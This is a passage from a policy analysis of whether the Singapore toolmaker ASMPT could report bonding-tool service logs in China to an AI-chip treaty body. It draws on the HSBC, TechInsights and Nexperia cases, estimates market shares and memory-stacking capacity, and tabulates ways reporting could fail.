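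Under the 2023 rules, foreign regulators can inspect through a cooperation agreement, and Chinese officials no longer have to lead the inspections. A company or its auditor still needs consent from the CSRC or another competent authority before cooperating with a foreign inspection. Working papers that auditors produce on the mainland must stay there unless officials approve their export.

The rules also require a listed company to get official approval and notify the secrecy authorities before it gives its auditor a document containing state secrets or the internal secrets of a government agency. Davis Polk had expected something like this from the drafts. A company that follows the rules will keep most secrets out of its auditor's files, so an American inspector can read the full, unredacted file without seeing them.

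Chinese factories could treat ASMPT in the same way. A factory with a military customer might curtain off half the room, take the engineer's phone, cover the serial plates on other machines and ask for service reports that omit use and output. The logs would be complete but contain very little. A treaty should therefore require each service entry to include at least the serial number, address, date and running hours, and forbid customers from having these left out.

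### Would Beijing do the same for bonders?

The obvious objection to this precedent is that tool records matter more to a government than audit papers do. An audit file shows whether an accountant checked a company's sales. A file on every TCB tool in China would give a rough ceiling on the country's output of AI processors, which Washington would want because it is trying to hold that output down. The CSRC defended the agreement by arguing that audit papers are harmless. Lee quotes one of its officials saying that the papers "generally do not contain state secrets" or other sensitive information.

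The departure of the five state-owned companies supports the objection. Lee thinks it probably means that Beijing sees the security risks of sharing data as greater than the benefits of an American listing. If Beijing preferred to withdraw PetroChina rather than open its auditor's files, it is hard to imagine Beijing volunteering a map of its AI packaging plants.

The best reply is that Beijing changed its view of what is secret when its interests changed. Chinese officials cited state secrets to withhold papers from the 2016 pilot. Six years later the CSRC described papers of the same kind as generally harmless, though auditors had not changed what they recorded. Beijing also let the PCAOB inspect audits of large state-owned companies, a category it had always treated as sensitive. An official who calls tool records a state secret today may therefore be stating an opening position in negotiations.

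This reply is persuasive if China has joined the treaty. Beijing would already have accepted a limit on its AI chips, and it could hardly expect other members to believe its figures without disclosing something about its capacity. It would also see the records of American, Korean and Taiwanese factories in return, which matters because the CSRC listed reciprocity first among the principles of the 2022 agreement. The treaty body could further reduce how much China has to reveal by sampling. The PCAOB does not examine every listed company each year, and it picked only eight audits in 2022. A treaty body could likewise pick a few factories at random and compare their full logs with what they had declared.

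I would put much less weight on the reply if China stayed out. Treaty members could copy the 2020 Act and tell Chinese factories that they would lose bonders, parts and repairs within two years unless Beijing allowed toolmakers to report. But the Act threatened companies that badly wanted a stock market on a scale only New York could offer. More than ten of them had already arranged second listings in Hong Kong as insurance. Chinese factories can already buy many ordinary bonders from Chinese makers, and Beijing might welcome a deadline that pushed them to buy the rest at home too. ASMPT would also lose its Chinese customers if Beijing let the deadline pass.

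## HSBC, TechInsights and Nexperia: pressure on firms that Beijing saw as acting against China

Audit firms could let American inspectors read their papers because Beijing had agreed to it in 2022. Under a treaty without China, ASMPT would have to report without such permission. The closest comparisons are firms that Beijing believed had sided with a foreign government against Chinese companies.

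The bank HSBC gave American prosecutors information about the telecoms company Huawei. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart Huawei's products and published its findings. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, lost control of its Chinese subsidiaries after the Dutch government and a Dutch court restrained the owner, though Nexperia had not informed on anybody. Other firms have given data to the US government and suffered no visible punishment.

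### What HSBC told American prosecutors

HSBC was Huawei's most important international bank and dealt with it in more than 40 countries, according to the Financial Times' *HSBC agrees to produce documents in Meng Wanzhou extradition row*. HSBC also banked for Skycom, a Hong Kong company that did business in Iran. Between 2010 and 2014 the bank cleared more than US$100 million of Skycom's transactions through the United States, which put it at risk of breaking American sanctions.

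Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, met a senior HSBC banker at a Hong Kong restaurant in August 2013, after press reports about Skycom, and showed him 16 slides, according to finews.asia's *U.K. Judge Blocks Huawei Request for HSBC Disclosure*. American prosecutors later accused her of hiding Huawei's control of Skycom from the bank.

HSBC had little choice about cooperating with those prosecutors. In 2012 it had avoided a trial over money laundering and sanctions breaches by paying US$1.9 billion and accepting five years of supervision. The agreement also obliged it to help the Justice Department. Reuters reported in 2019 that the bank's lawyers began examining its Huawei business in late 2016 and gave the department their findings in 2017. HSBC also stopped doing business with Huawei. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng at Vancouver airport at Washington's request.

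In July 2020 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, accused HSBC of helping to frame Huawei. The bank replied that it had only answered the US Justice Department's demands for facts and had no part in the decision to prosecute. That September the Ministry of Commerce published rules for its Unreliable Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations, and the Global Times, a party-owned newspaper, suggested that HSBC could be among the first names on it. The bank's shares in Hong Kong soon fell to their lowest price in 25 years. But several news organisations had just published leaked reports on suspicious money transfers through HSBC and other banks, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the threat caused.

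China never put HSBC on the list, and no Chinese authority has announced any penalty against the bank over Huawei. China's harshest apparent response to Meng's arrest was to detain two Canadians with no connection to HSBC, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, days later. It released them in September 2021, within hours of her release. Beijing denied that the cases were linked.

### The fight over HSBC's documents

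Meng's lawyers wanted to use HSBC's records to show that the bank had known about Skycom all along. HSBC said it had processed the payments unknowingly. The lawyers also alleged that American officials had sent Canada an incomplete version of the slides, according to Quartz's *Huawei CFO Meng Wanzhou sues HSBC in the UK*.

Meng Wanzhou's application in London relied on the Bankers' Books Evidence Act 1879. Peters & Peters' *UK High Court refuses Meng Wanzhou disclosure application* (2021) reports that it sought a wide range of material, including HSBC's compliance records. On 19 February 2021 the High Court held that it had no jurisdiction to order this. The judge also read "books" to mean ledgers and similar entries, not everything a bank writes down. Shearman & Sterling's *UK Court Confirms Limited Disclosure of Banking Records* (2021) describes the approach as narrow, both on what people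 can obtain under the Act and on who can obtain it. Huawei also had to pay £80,000 towards HSBC's costs, according to finews.asia.

Meng then sued in Hong Kong, and in April 2021 HSBC agreed to produce documents there, but the Canadian judge refused that July to admit them as evidence. In September 2021 Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors in which she accepted that her statements about Skycom had been untrue, and she then flew home. The prosecutors later dropped the charges against her.

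A Chinese factory could try the same thing against ASMPT. If the owner of the Suzhou plant in the earlier example learned that ASMPT had reported four bonders, it could ask a Hong Kong court for the correspondence, and ASMPT might settle to protect its Chinese sales. A Hong Kong judge might give little weight to a Singaporean law making the correspondence confidential.

### HSBC's business in China afterwards

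HSBC expanded in mainland China after the state media campaign. In 2022 it raised its stake in its mainland securities venture from 51% to 90% and completed its purchase of the other half of its life insurance business there. In 2023 it agreed to buy Citigroup's mainland wealth management business for individuals. The securities and insurance deals needed the approval of Chinese regulators, who could easily have delayed them.

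There are some signs that Beijing disfavoured HSBC, but none that anyone can firmly trace to Huawei. In August 2019 China's central bank left HSBC off an enlarged panel of 18 banks whose quotes set a benchmark lending rate, but included Citigroup and Standard Chartered. Later the Chinese insurer Ping An, then HSBC's largest shareholder, campaigned for the bank to split off its Asian business, and other shareholders voted the idea down in May 2023. Some observers suspected that officials had encouraged the campaign. Ping An gave commercial reasons, which were plausible because HSBC's returns had been poor for years.

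HSBC tried harder to please Beijing on another matter. In June 2020 its Asia chief signed a petition supporting the National Security Law, after a former Hong Kong leader publicly criticised the bank's silence. That dispute was about Hong Kong politics, so it is weak evidence of how the bank would respond to the next request from American prosecutors.

HSBC's size probably protected it. It is the largest bank in Hong Kong, prints most of the city's banknotes and has long helped Chinese companies borrow abroad. ASMPT is far less important, although its customers would miss its machines. HSBC could also truthfully say that American law had compelled it to cooperate, which is one more reason for a treaty to make reporting compulsory.

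ASMPT's reports could be easier to keep confidential than HSBC's information, which became public because prosecutors used it in a criminal case against a famous executive. A treaty body could act on the reports without publishing them, by sending inspectors or asking a government to explain a discrepancy, though the factory concerned might still guess the source.

### TechInsights and the ban on sending data

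TechInsights buys electronic products, takes them apart and sells reports on how they work. In September 2023 it examined Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and found an advanced processor that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made despite American export controls. In 2024 it found a chip from Taiwan's TSMC in a Huawei AI processor. In early October 2025 it reported that Huawei's newer Ascend 910C contained silicon from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025), the firm's work exposed Huawei's continuing reliance on foreign chips.

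On 9 October 2025, days after the Ascend findings, the Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights and its branches on the Unreliable Entity List, among 14 foreign entities. Under the list's rules, in force since September 2020, officials must consider how much a foreign organisation has harmed Chinese companies or China's sovereignty, security or development interests, and whether it has followed normal market rules. They can then restrict its trade, its investments and its staff's entry to China. They first used the list in February 2023, against the American arms makers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Missiles & Defense, over weapons sales to Taiwan.

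The announcement contained three prohibitions, which China Daily (2025) carried in English:

1. The listed entities may not import from or export to China.
2. They may not make new investments in China.
3. Organisations and individuals in China may not do business or cooperate with them, "particularly the transmission of data and provision of sensitive information to them".

Earlier listings had mainly used the first two, according to CISTEC's *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025). The third applies to anyone in China who might supply the information. In the Chinese text posted by the Shenzhen Commerce Bureau, it covers people and organisations "within the borders", a phrase that excludes Hong Kong in other Chinese laws.

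In a statement, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) cited the list's own rules, the Foreign Trade Law, the National Security Law and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law as the legal basis. It accused the group as a whole of military cooperation with Taiwan, hostile statements about China and having "assisted foreign governments in suppressing Chinese enterprises". The last charge fits TechInsights best. The firm's findings had helped American officials, though it had published or sold them like any other research.

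MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) notes that China tightened its rare-earth export controls at the same time as it blacklisted the firm. The Chinese and American presidents were due to meet at the end of the month, so Beijing may also have wanted leverage. That could explain why it acted in October 2025 and not two years earlier, when the phone teardown caused more public embarrassment. But TechInsights' work must be the reason Beijing chose this firm, since Beijing had no other obvious quarrel with it.

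TechInsights is a private company and does not publish its accounts, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the ban has cost it. Chinese chipmakers were natural customers for its reports and can no longer buy them. The firm can still get Huawei phones, which are sold in many countries. Huawei's AI processors are harder to get, because Huawei sells most of them in China, where anyone who supplied one to TechInsights would be breaking the ban. TechInsights still published an analysis of the processor in Huawei's newest phone in December 2025, two months after the listing. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) gives no date on which China lifted the restrictions.

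### If China listed the treaty body, or ASMPT

If Beijing listed the treaty body and imposed a ban like the one on TechInsights, ASMPT's Shanghai subsidiary could not legally send it anything. Several of the legal questions about Article 36 of the Data Security Law would then no longer matter, including whether the treaty body was a foreign law enforcement institution and whether a log contained important data.

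Listing ASMPT would be far worse for the company. Its Singapore factory could not sell machines to China, and Chinese customers could not deal with the parent. This would put at risk most of the HK$1.54 billion in gross profit that ASMPT earns in China in half a year. Because the Shanghai subsidiary is an organisation in China, it could not send service logs to its parent if Beijing applied the third prohibition literally.

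Beijing has milder options, and its treatment of Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, is probably a better model for a toolmaker. China put Illumina on its unreliable entity list in February 2025 and a month later banned it from exporting new sequencers to China. Laboratories could still buy the chemicals for machines they already owned. China lifted the export ban that November, during the trade truce with Washington, but kept Illumina on the list. A similar measure against ASMPT would stop sales of new TCB tools but still allow repairs to old ones, so engineers would keep visiting factories and might keep writing logs.

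### How Nexperia lost its Chinese half

Nexperia makes simple chips such as transistors and diodes, thousands of which can go into one car. Its headquarters are in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, and its main wafer factories are in Germany and Britain. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020.

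Washington put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and in September 2025 it announced the affiliates rule, which threatened to extend the restrictions to Nexperia. On 30 September the Dutch minister of economic affairs used the 1952 Goods Availability Act to take control of major decisions at Nexperia. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) blamed serious governance shortcomings and said the aim was to keep the company's products available in an emergency. According to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*, the Dutch newspaper NRC's sources accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, of moving British manufacturing secrets to another of his companies in China.

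On 1 October the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist court in Amsterdam, suspended Zhang by emergency order. On 7 October, after a hearing, it kept the suspension in place, appointed a director with the deciding vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The court acted independently of the minister, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Zhang had a fairly clear conflict of interest, because Nexperia had a supply contract with a wafer company he had founded. According to court documents, he had pushed for US$200 million of orders when Nexperia needed US$70 million to US$80 million.

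China retaliated within days of the minister's order. On 4 October the Ministry of Commerce issued a notice forbidding Nexperia's Chinese companies and their subcontractors to export certain products made in China, according to GPS Daily's *Chipmaker Nexperia says banned from exporting from China*. By early November some carmakers had only a few days' supply of chips left, and Volkswagen was looking for other suppliers. After talks with Washington and European governments, Beijing began to grant exemptions, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order. The ban worked at least in part, since stopping the export of ordinary car parts got Beijing one of the things it wanted within seven weeks.

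ASMPT has factories in Shenzhen and Huizhou, and Beijing could issue the same kind of notice for the machines and parts they ship. If ASMPT's factories in Singapore and Malaysia rely on those parts, the notice could delay deliveries to Taiwan and Korea too. The earlier estimate of ASMPT's losses counts only its sales in China, so it leaves out the effect of these delays.

### Seals, hard disks and computer accounts

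The Dutch concession didn't reunite Nexperia. On 18 October 2025 its Chinese unit had told employees to take instructions only from local managers and to reject directives from abroad, according to Caixin's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025). Headquarters complained in Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) that the local managers had also taken the Chinese companies' official seals, opened unauthorised bank accounts and told customers to pay into them. A Chinese company normally signs contracts by stamping them with its seal, so whoever holds the seal can usually act for the company, whatever its owners abroad say. Headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October, saying that the Chinese unit had not paid for them.

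Nexperia's headquarters and its Chinese unit also fought over computers. Nexperia (2026) says that the Chinese managers had ordered staff to remove hard disks from company laptops and to move more than 100 computers and other devices needed for production to a different network. On the evening of 3 March 2026, headquarters disabled the accounts of all staff in China. According to the Chinese unit, cited in Gasgoo's *Nexperia China Operations Disrupted, Control Dispute Further Escalates* (2026), this shut them out of Microsoft's office software and SAP, the system that handled orders. The Chinese unit said the lockout disrupted production, but headquarters replied that it had locked no manufacturing systems and that local staff fixed any side effects within hours. China's commerce ministry warned that the Dutch side would bear full responsibility for any new chip crisis, according to China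 Daily's *China cautions Nexperia over actions threatening chip supply chain* (2026).

By September 2026 Nexperia had in practice split in two, and headquarters had no access to the packaging plants in China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Chinese half had found Chinese wafer suppliers and expected to make its three main product lines entirely from domestic sources by the end of the year. Headquarters was expanding production in Malaysia and the Philippines.

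Nexperia's Dutch headquarters could not get the accounts of its Chinese subsidiaries, although it still formally owned them. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company said it was sending Wingtech monthly financial information while its own questions about the subsidiaries went unanswered.

### Two courts that do not recognise each other

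In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation into Nexperia and kept its emergency measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares and that only the voting rights have been temporarily transferred.

Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May, seeking 8 billion yuan (about US$1.2 billion) and the return of control of Nexperia. In August the court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its sister company ITEC, along with their shares in five Chinese subsidiaries. China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026) describes ITEC as a maker of semiconductor equipment, and ITEC's products include die bonders. A Dutch bonder maker has therefore already had its mainland assets frozen in a dispute that was not about bonders. Nexperia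 (2026) played down the order as a routine step in Chinese lawsuits and said the subsidiaries had been outside its control since October 2025.

In November Nexperia filed a lawsuit in the Netherlands against Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese unit, seeking damages it estimated at US$2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. According to Wingtech's filing, the penalty for most breaches would be €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials running Nexperia were about to approach possible investors. Wingtech accused the officials of planning to leave it with the Chinese companies and a minority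 stake in the rest. The officials denied seeking to split the group but said the Chinese companies had in effect already separated.

Wingtech says the Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China and that anyone who helps to breach the Dongguan court's orders may face liability there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The dispute has hurt Wingtech financially. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that its shares had fallen more than 70% during 2026 and its revenue for the first nine months had fallen 93%. Much of the fall in revenue is probably an accounting effect, since Wingtech can no longer count Nexperia's sales as its own.

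### Service logs after a split

Nexperia's experience matters most for the logs that ASMPT's mainland engineers write. If the head of the Shanghai subsidiary told them to ignore instructions from Singapore, they would keep visiting factories, because customers would still pay for repairs, but they could stop entering reports in the group's database. Anything stored only on a Shanghai server or an engineer's laptop would be out of reach.

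The Singapore head office would then have to decide whether to close the Shanghai staff's accounts. If it left the accounts open, people it no longer controlled could look up machines in Taiwan and Korea. If it closed them, as Nexperia did, it would lose whatever the more loyal engineers were still sending. A Singapore court could order the Shanghai managers to hand over the logs, but it would have little leverage over them, since a salaried manager in Shanghai may own nothing in Singapore. The Dutch court can at least fine Wingtech, which owns valuable shares in the Netherlands.

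ASMPT is less likely to break apart than Nexperia was. Nexperia's Chinese managers had the backing of a Chinese owner that was itself fighting headquarters. ASMPT owns its main mainland subsidiaries outright and has no large mainland shareholder, so rebellious managers would need support from officials. A yearly list of TCB tools would give them little reason to rebel. A treaty that banned sales of machines and parts to China might give them one, because the mainland staff could then save their jobs by building and repairing machines without support from Singapore. ASMPT's growing development company in Shanghai would make that easier.

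This is another reason for engineers to type their reports straight into a Singapore system. If the mainland staff later broke away, that system would still hold every report entered up to that day. The treaty should also oblige ASMPT to tell the treaty body within a few days if entries from the mainland stop. Otherwise the treaty body could mistake a list that nobody was updating for a sign that nothing had changed at a factory.

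### Firms that gave Washington data and escaped punishment

Cases like these become news because something went wrong. Many firms have given foreign governments information about business in China without any publicly known trouble.

The largest example is a survey from the 2021 chip shortage. In September 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers for details of their stocks, orders, delivery times and largest customers. Answers were voluntary, but the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said she could compel companies that refused. Chinese state media attacked the request as an attempt to obtain trade secrets. By early 2022 the department had more than 150 responses, including from nearly every large chip producer. TSMC said it had protected its customers' confidential data, and the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly left out customers' names.

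China did not announce a penalty against any company for answering. In May 2023, 18 months later, it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker that had answered. Officials cited security flaws in Micron's products, but most observers saw the ban as retaliation for American chip controls.

The survey is fairly weak evidence about ASMPT's case. So many companies answered that Beijing could hardly punish them all, and their answers said little about any particular Chinese factory. They also withheld names, which a treaty body would need. The survey does suggest that companies are safer when many of them report, which is another argument for requiring reports from every maker of TCB tools at once.

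TSMC's conduct in October 2024 is a closer match. After TechInsights found the TSMC chip in Huawei's processor, TSMC told the Commerce Department and stopped supplying the Chinese customer it suspected of passing chips on. It had reported a named Chinese buyer to a foreign government on a highly sensitive subject, and the report had consequences. China took no public action against TSMC, but it blacklisted TechInsights a year later.

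TSMC had some excuse, since it was reporting a possible breach of American law involving its own products. ASMPT could make the same argument if a treaty became law in Singapore. But Chinese companies buy a great many chips from TSMC that American rules still allow, and they have no adequate replacement for the most advanced ones, whereas Chinese industry can do without TechInsights' reports.

| Firm | Did it pass on information about a Chinese company? | What China did | Did the firm change its conduct? |
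|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | Yes, to American prosecutors | State media attacks and talk of blacklisting, but no announced penalty | It gave Meng documents in Hong Kong, but did not take back what it had told prosecutors |
| TechInsights | Yes, in published research | A ban on all trade and data, which covers unrelated reports too | No, it went on analysing Huawei products |
| Nexperia | No, the dispute was about who controls the company | An export ban on ordinary car chips, then court freezes on its assets | It moved production out of China, and the Dutch government suspended its order |
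| TSMC, 2024 | Yes, to the Commerce Department | Nothing in public | It stopped supplying the customer |
| Chipmakers in the 2021 survey | Mostly general data without names | Criticism in state media | They answered, but several withheld customers' names |

The pattern is consistent with Beijing punishing firms when doing so does China little harm, but five cases cannot prove this. The cases also leave out any punishment that was not made public, since a state-owned factory can stop using a bank or toolmaker without saying why.

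Nexperia does not fit this explanation neatly, because the export ban also stopped sales from a Chinese-owned factory. Beijing evidently accepted those lost sales to defend a Chinese owner's control of a whole company, but it has been more careful in disputes over information alone.

On this reading, ASMPT's safety depends on how badly Chinese factories need its machines. That need is considerable in 2026, while packaging contractors are busy, but it will shrink as Chinese toolmakers improve. It could shrink faster if the MATCH Act or a treaty cut off ASMPT's sales and servicing.

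## What a treaty body would miss without ASMPT's reports

If Beijing frightened ASMPT into not reporting, how much the treaty body missed would depend on how many of the TCB tools in China came from ASMPT. The company does not publish that number. Figures for the world market are easier to find, but most come from the toolmakers.

### Who makes TCB tools

In July 2025 ASMPT (2025) announced that it had installed more than 500 TCB tools, which it described as the largest installed base in the world. The total must be well above that now, because its TCB revenue more than doubled in 2025.

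The Korean company Hanmi looks much bigger when measured by sales of TCB tools for HBM. TechInsights, the research firm that China blacklisted, estimates that Hanmi earned US$247.7 million from these tools in the first nine months of 2025, or 71.2% of all such sales. SEMES, a Samsung subsidiary, had 13.1%. ASMPT had 5.6%, which works out to just under US$20 million, and so did Japan's Yamaha Robotics, which absorbed the bonder maker Shinkawa. Hanmi released these estimates, according to Asia Business Daily. It was still using the 71.2% figure in March 2026, and no newer public count seems to have replaced it.

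The two companies' claims are compatible because an installed base includes many years of sales for every purpose, while TechInsights counted nine months of sales for memory only. ASMPT is strongest in the tools that package processors. Some of these set the processor and its memory on the silicon slab (chip-to-wafer bonding), and others mount the whole assembly on its larger base (chip-to-substrate bonding).

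ASMPT estimates that customers spent about US$760 million on TCB tools of all kinds in 2025. In March 2026 it said it aims for 35% to 40% of the market, but it did not say what share it had. If HBM tools kept selling at the pace TechInsights found, they accounted for roughly US$464 million of the 2025 total, leaving about US$296 million for processors. ASMPT would have needed between 80% and 95% of the processor tools to reach its target that year. That is possible, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same machines. ASMPT also says it shipped a sizeable share of HBM tools in the last quarter of 2025, which TechInsights' nine-month figures leave out.

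ASMPT's lead in bonding tools for processors may be narrowing. In July 2025 it called itself the sole supplier of chip-to-substrate TCB tools to the packaging partner of a leading contract chipmaker. By August 2026 it was calling itself the primary supplier for this kind of bonding, according to Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for more than 50 chip-to-substrate bonding tools* (2026). This may only be a change in wording. But in September the Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026) reported that Hanmi had begun supplying bonders for AI processors to a Taiwanese chipmaker's production line, the first Korean tools of this type to qualify there. Hanmi showed both chip-to-substrate and chip-to-wafer models at a Taipei trade fair that month, according to Financial News (2026).

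ASMPT's sales to memory makers are uneven. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, ASMPT reported record orders for chip-to-substrate tools but said that HBM customers had postponed their larger investments. The memory industry was reconsidering how to balance density, heat and cost in the newest stacks.

Several smaller competitors matter to a treaty too. Korea's Hanwha Semitech returned to profit in the second quarter of 2026 because of its TCB tools, according to *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools as TCB turns profitable* (Fan, 2026). The Dutch company Besi reported in February that, by its own count, five customers had adopted its TCB tool for processors, memory and optical parts (Besi, 2026). Kulicke and Soffa, an American-listed maker of wire bonders run from Singapore, also sells TCB tools.

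These foreign makers are all headquartered in Singapore, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands, so those four governments could require reports on nearly every TCB tool that China imports. SEMES's records would be the least independent, because Samsung owns the company and is its main customer.

### Chinese bonder makers

Outsiders know much less about bonders made in China. Electronic Times reported in September 2026 that three large Chinese equipment makers, NAURA, AMEC and Hwatsing, were moving into packaging. They are known for machines that etch, coat and polish wafers, and are using that experience to build hybrid bonders and machines that thin and cut wafers. The newspaper describes this as part of China's response to American export controls.

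Hybrid bonders can also stack memory, but they are not TCB tools, so a treaty that listed only TCB tools would miss them, including the Chinese ones. Besi had taken orders for more than 150 hybrid bonders from 18 customers by February 2026, so the technology is already spreading.

TechInsights estimates that all but the top four makers share only 4.5% of HBM tool sales. That share would have to include Hanwha, Besi and any Chinese maker TechInsights knew about. Since October 2025 it has been illegal for anyone in China to give TechInsights data, so its estimates will probably be least reliable for China, the country a treaty body would ask about first.

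In April 2025 TrendForce (2025) relayed a Korean report that Chinese memory makers were ordering more TCB tools as they expanded production of HBM2, an older generation. TrendForce did not name the suppliers. In March 2026 Hanmi presented a new bonder for AI processors at a Chinese trade fair, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time*. That suggests Hanmi still wants Chinese customers, despite the 2025 rumour that it would stop shipping to them.

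### One hundred bonders

Suppose a country outside the treaty has 100 TCB tools, of which ASMPT made 40, other foreign companies 20 and local companies 40. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not an estimate for China.

| Who reports | Machines the treaty body knows about | Machines it does not know about |
|---|---|---|
| ASMPT and the other foreign makers | 60 | 40 |
| The other foreign makers, without ASMPT | 20 | 80 |

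Without ASMPT's reports, the treaty body would lose two-thirds of its coverage. It would not see the 40 local machines even with the reports, because the country is outside the treaty.

The result depends heavily on ASMPT's share of the 60 foreign machines. If that share were only 5.6%, the same as its share of HBM tool sales in 2025, ASMPT would have made about three of them. Losing its reports would then reduce coverage from 60 machines to 57, and the treaty body would have much more reason to worry about Hanmi.

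Negotiators should therefore find out how many TCB tools ASMPT has ever delivered to the mainland before they build a treaty around the company. Singapore's government could ask ASMPT in confidence. The answer would not identify any factory, and the Singapore head office could probably work it out from its own sales records.

### What one missing machine could produce

The number of memory stacks a bonder can make in a year is:

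dies per hour × 8,760 hours × share of time in use × share of stacks that work ÷ dies per stack

The number of dies per stack is fairly certain, because ASMPT has orders for tools to build 12-layer HBM4 stacks and is developing the process for 16 layers. It advertises the speed and yield of its coming TCB tools without giving figures, so the other inputs below are assumptions with deliberately wide ranges.

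| Input or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies placed per hour | 300 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Share of time in use | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Share of stacks that work | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Dies per stack | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Stacks per year | 49,000 | 394,000 | 1,248,000 |
| Processors supplied, at eight stacks each | 6,200 | 49,000 | 156,000 |

The middle case is below the 68,000 processors a year in the earlier illustration because it allows for failed stacks and more idle time. Even in the low case, one bonder could stack the memory for about 17 processors a day, more than the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

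In the example of 100 bonders, a treaty body without ASMPT's reports would miss 40 machines. At the middle rate, those machines could supply almost 2 million processors a year, about a tenth of all the frontier AI chips Epoch AI counted worldwide. The real number would be lower because not all 40 would be stacking memory.

The high estimate is 25 times the low one, and ASMPT could narrow that gap a lot. It knows how fast each model works, and it can estimate fairly well how many hours a machine runs from its service logs and spare-part sales. With those two inputs settled, uncertainty about yield and stack height would leave only about a twofold range. A list of serial numbers and addresses would not narrow the range at all, so running hours belong in every report.

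ASMPT is strongest in chip-to-substrate tools, which make only one placement per processor because they mount a finished assembly on its base. One machine could finish about 187,000 processors a year if each placement took two minutes, the machine ran 75% of the time and 95% of the joints worked. But a factory can do this step in an oven instead if it accepts more warping. ASMPT's reports would therefore be most complete for the machines a cheat needs least, because it is easier to do without a chip-to-substrate bonder than without one that stacks memory.

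### Silence, delay and falsehood

If the treaty sets a due date for ASMPT's report, a treaty body can easily notice that ASMPT has sent nothing. It would then have to reconstruct the missing list from other evidence, which is a poor substitute.

Customs data would show packaging machines crossing borders, but not always which kind. The six-digit code that countries share covers wire bonders, die bonders and TCB tools, although some countries add digits of their own. An analyst could pick out likely TCB tools by price, since a wire bonder costs a small fraction as much. Customs data would not include a machine that ASMPT built in Shanghai and sold in Suzhou, because it would not cross a border.

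Company accounts are even vaguer. ASMPT gives a single revenue figure for China, and other toolmakers can also avoid disclosing their largest sales. Hanmi did not disclose the customer or value of its Taiwanese contract, and Electronic Times estimates that the order was just under the size that Korean rules require companies to announce.

The harm from a late report is proportional to the delay. If ASMPT reported a delivery six months late, the bonder could, at the middle rate above, have stacked the memory for about 25,000 processors before the treaty body knew the machine existed. Export papers would show when the bonder left Singapore, so the treaty body could detect most delays by comparing that date with the one ASMPT reported.

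ASMPT could also give notice before delivery, because customers order these machines well in advance. In the third quarter of 2026 its new orders were 1.69 times its sales, and long delivery times were holding back its advanced-packaging revenue. The treaty could require one entry when a customer orders a TCB tool and another when an engineer installs it. Order entries alone would overstate deliveries, since customers sometimes cancel. Cancellation fees were the main reason ASMPT's adjusted profit rose in the last quarter of 2025.

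Vague reports are harder to deal with than late ones. An inspector could learn almost nothing from an entry such as "one bonding system, eastern China", yet ASMPT could say, perhaps truthfully, that Chinese data law forbade it to write more. The treaty should require the company to name the law it is relying on whenever it leaves a required field blank.

False reports are the most dangerous because they can look complete. ASMPT or one of its employees might leave a machine out, give the wrong address or enter a TCB tool as an ordinary die bonder. A customer might deceive ASMPT by buying through a shell company and moving the machine after the last service visit. The best check depends on which of these has happened:

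| Failure | Customs data | Toolmakers' accounts | Site inspections | Rivals' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASMPT sends no report | Rough number of imported machines | Revenue by region only | A count at known factories | A rough idea of ASMPT's market share |
| The report is late | Show the delay if the machine crossed a border | Too general to help | Factory papers may give the installation date | Seldom help |
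| The report leaves out a machine | Show it if it crossed a border | Could show it if auditors see individual invoices | Find it only if inspectors visit the right building | May show it if a rival's engineer works there |
| The report gives a wrong address | Often name an importer, not the factory | Show who paid, which may be a shell company | Find that the machine is missing | May show where it went |
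| The report calls a TCB tool a die bonder | The price may look wrong | The price may look wrong | Reveal the true type at once | Seldom help |

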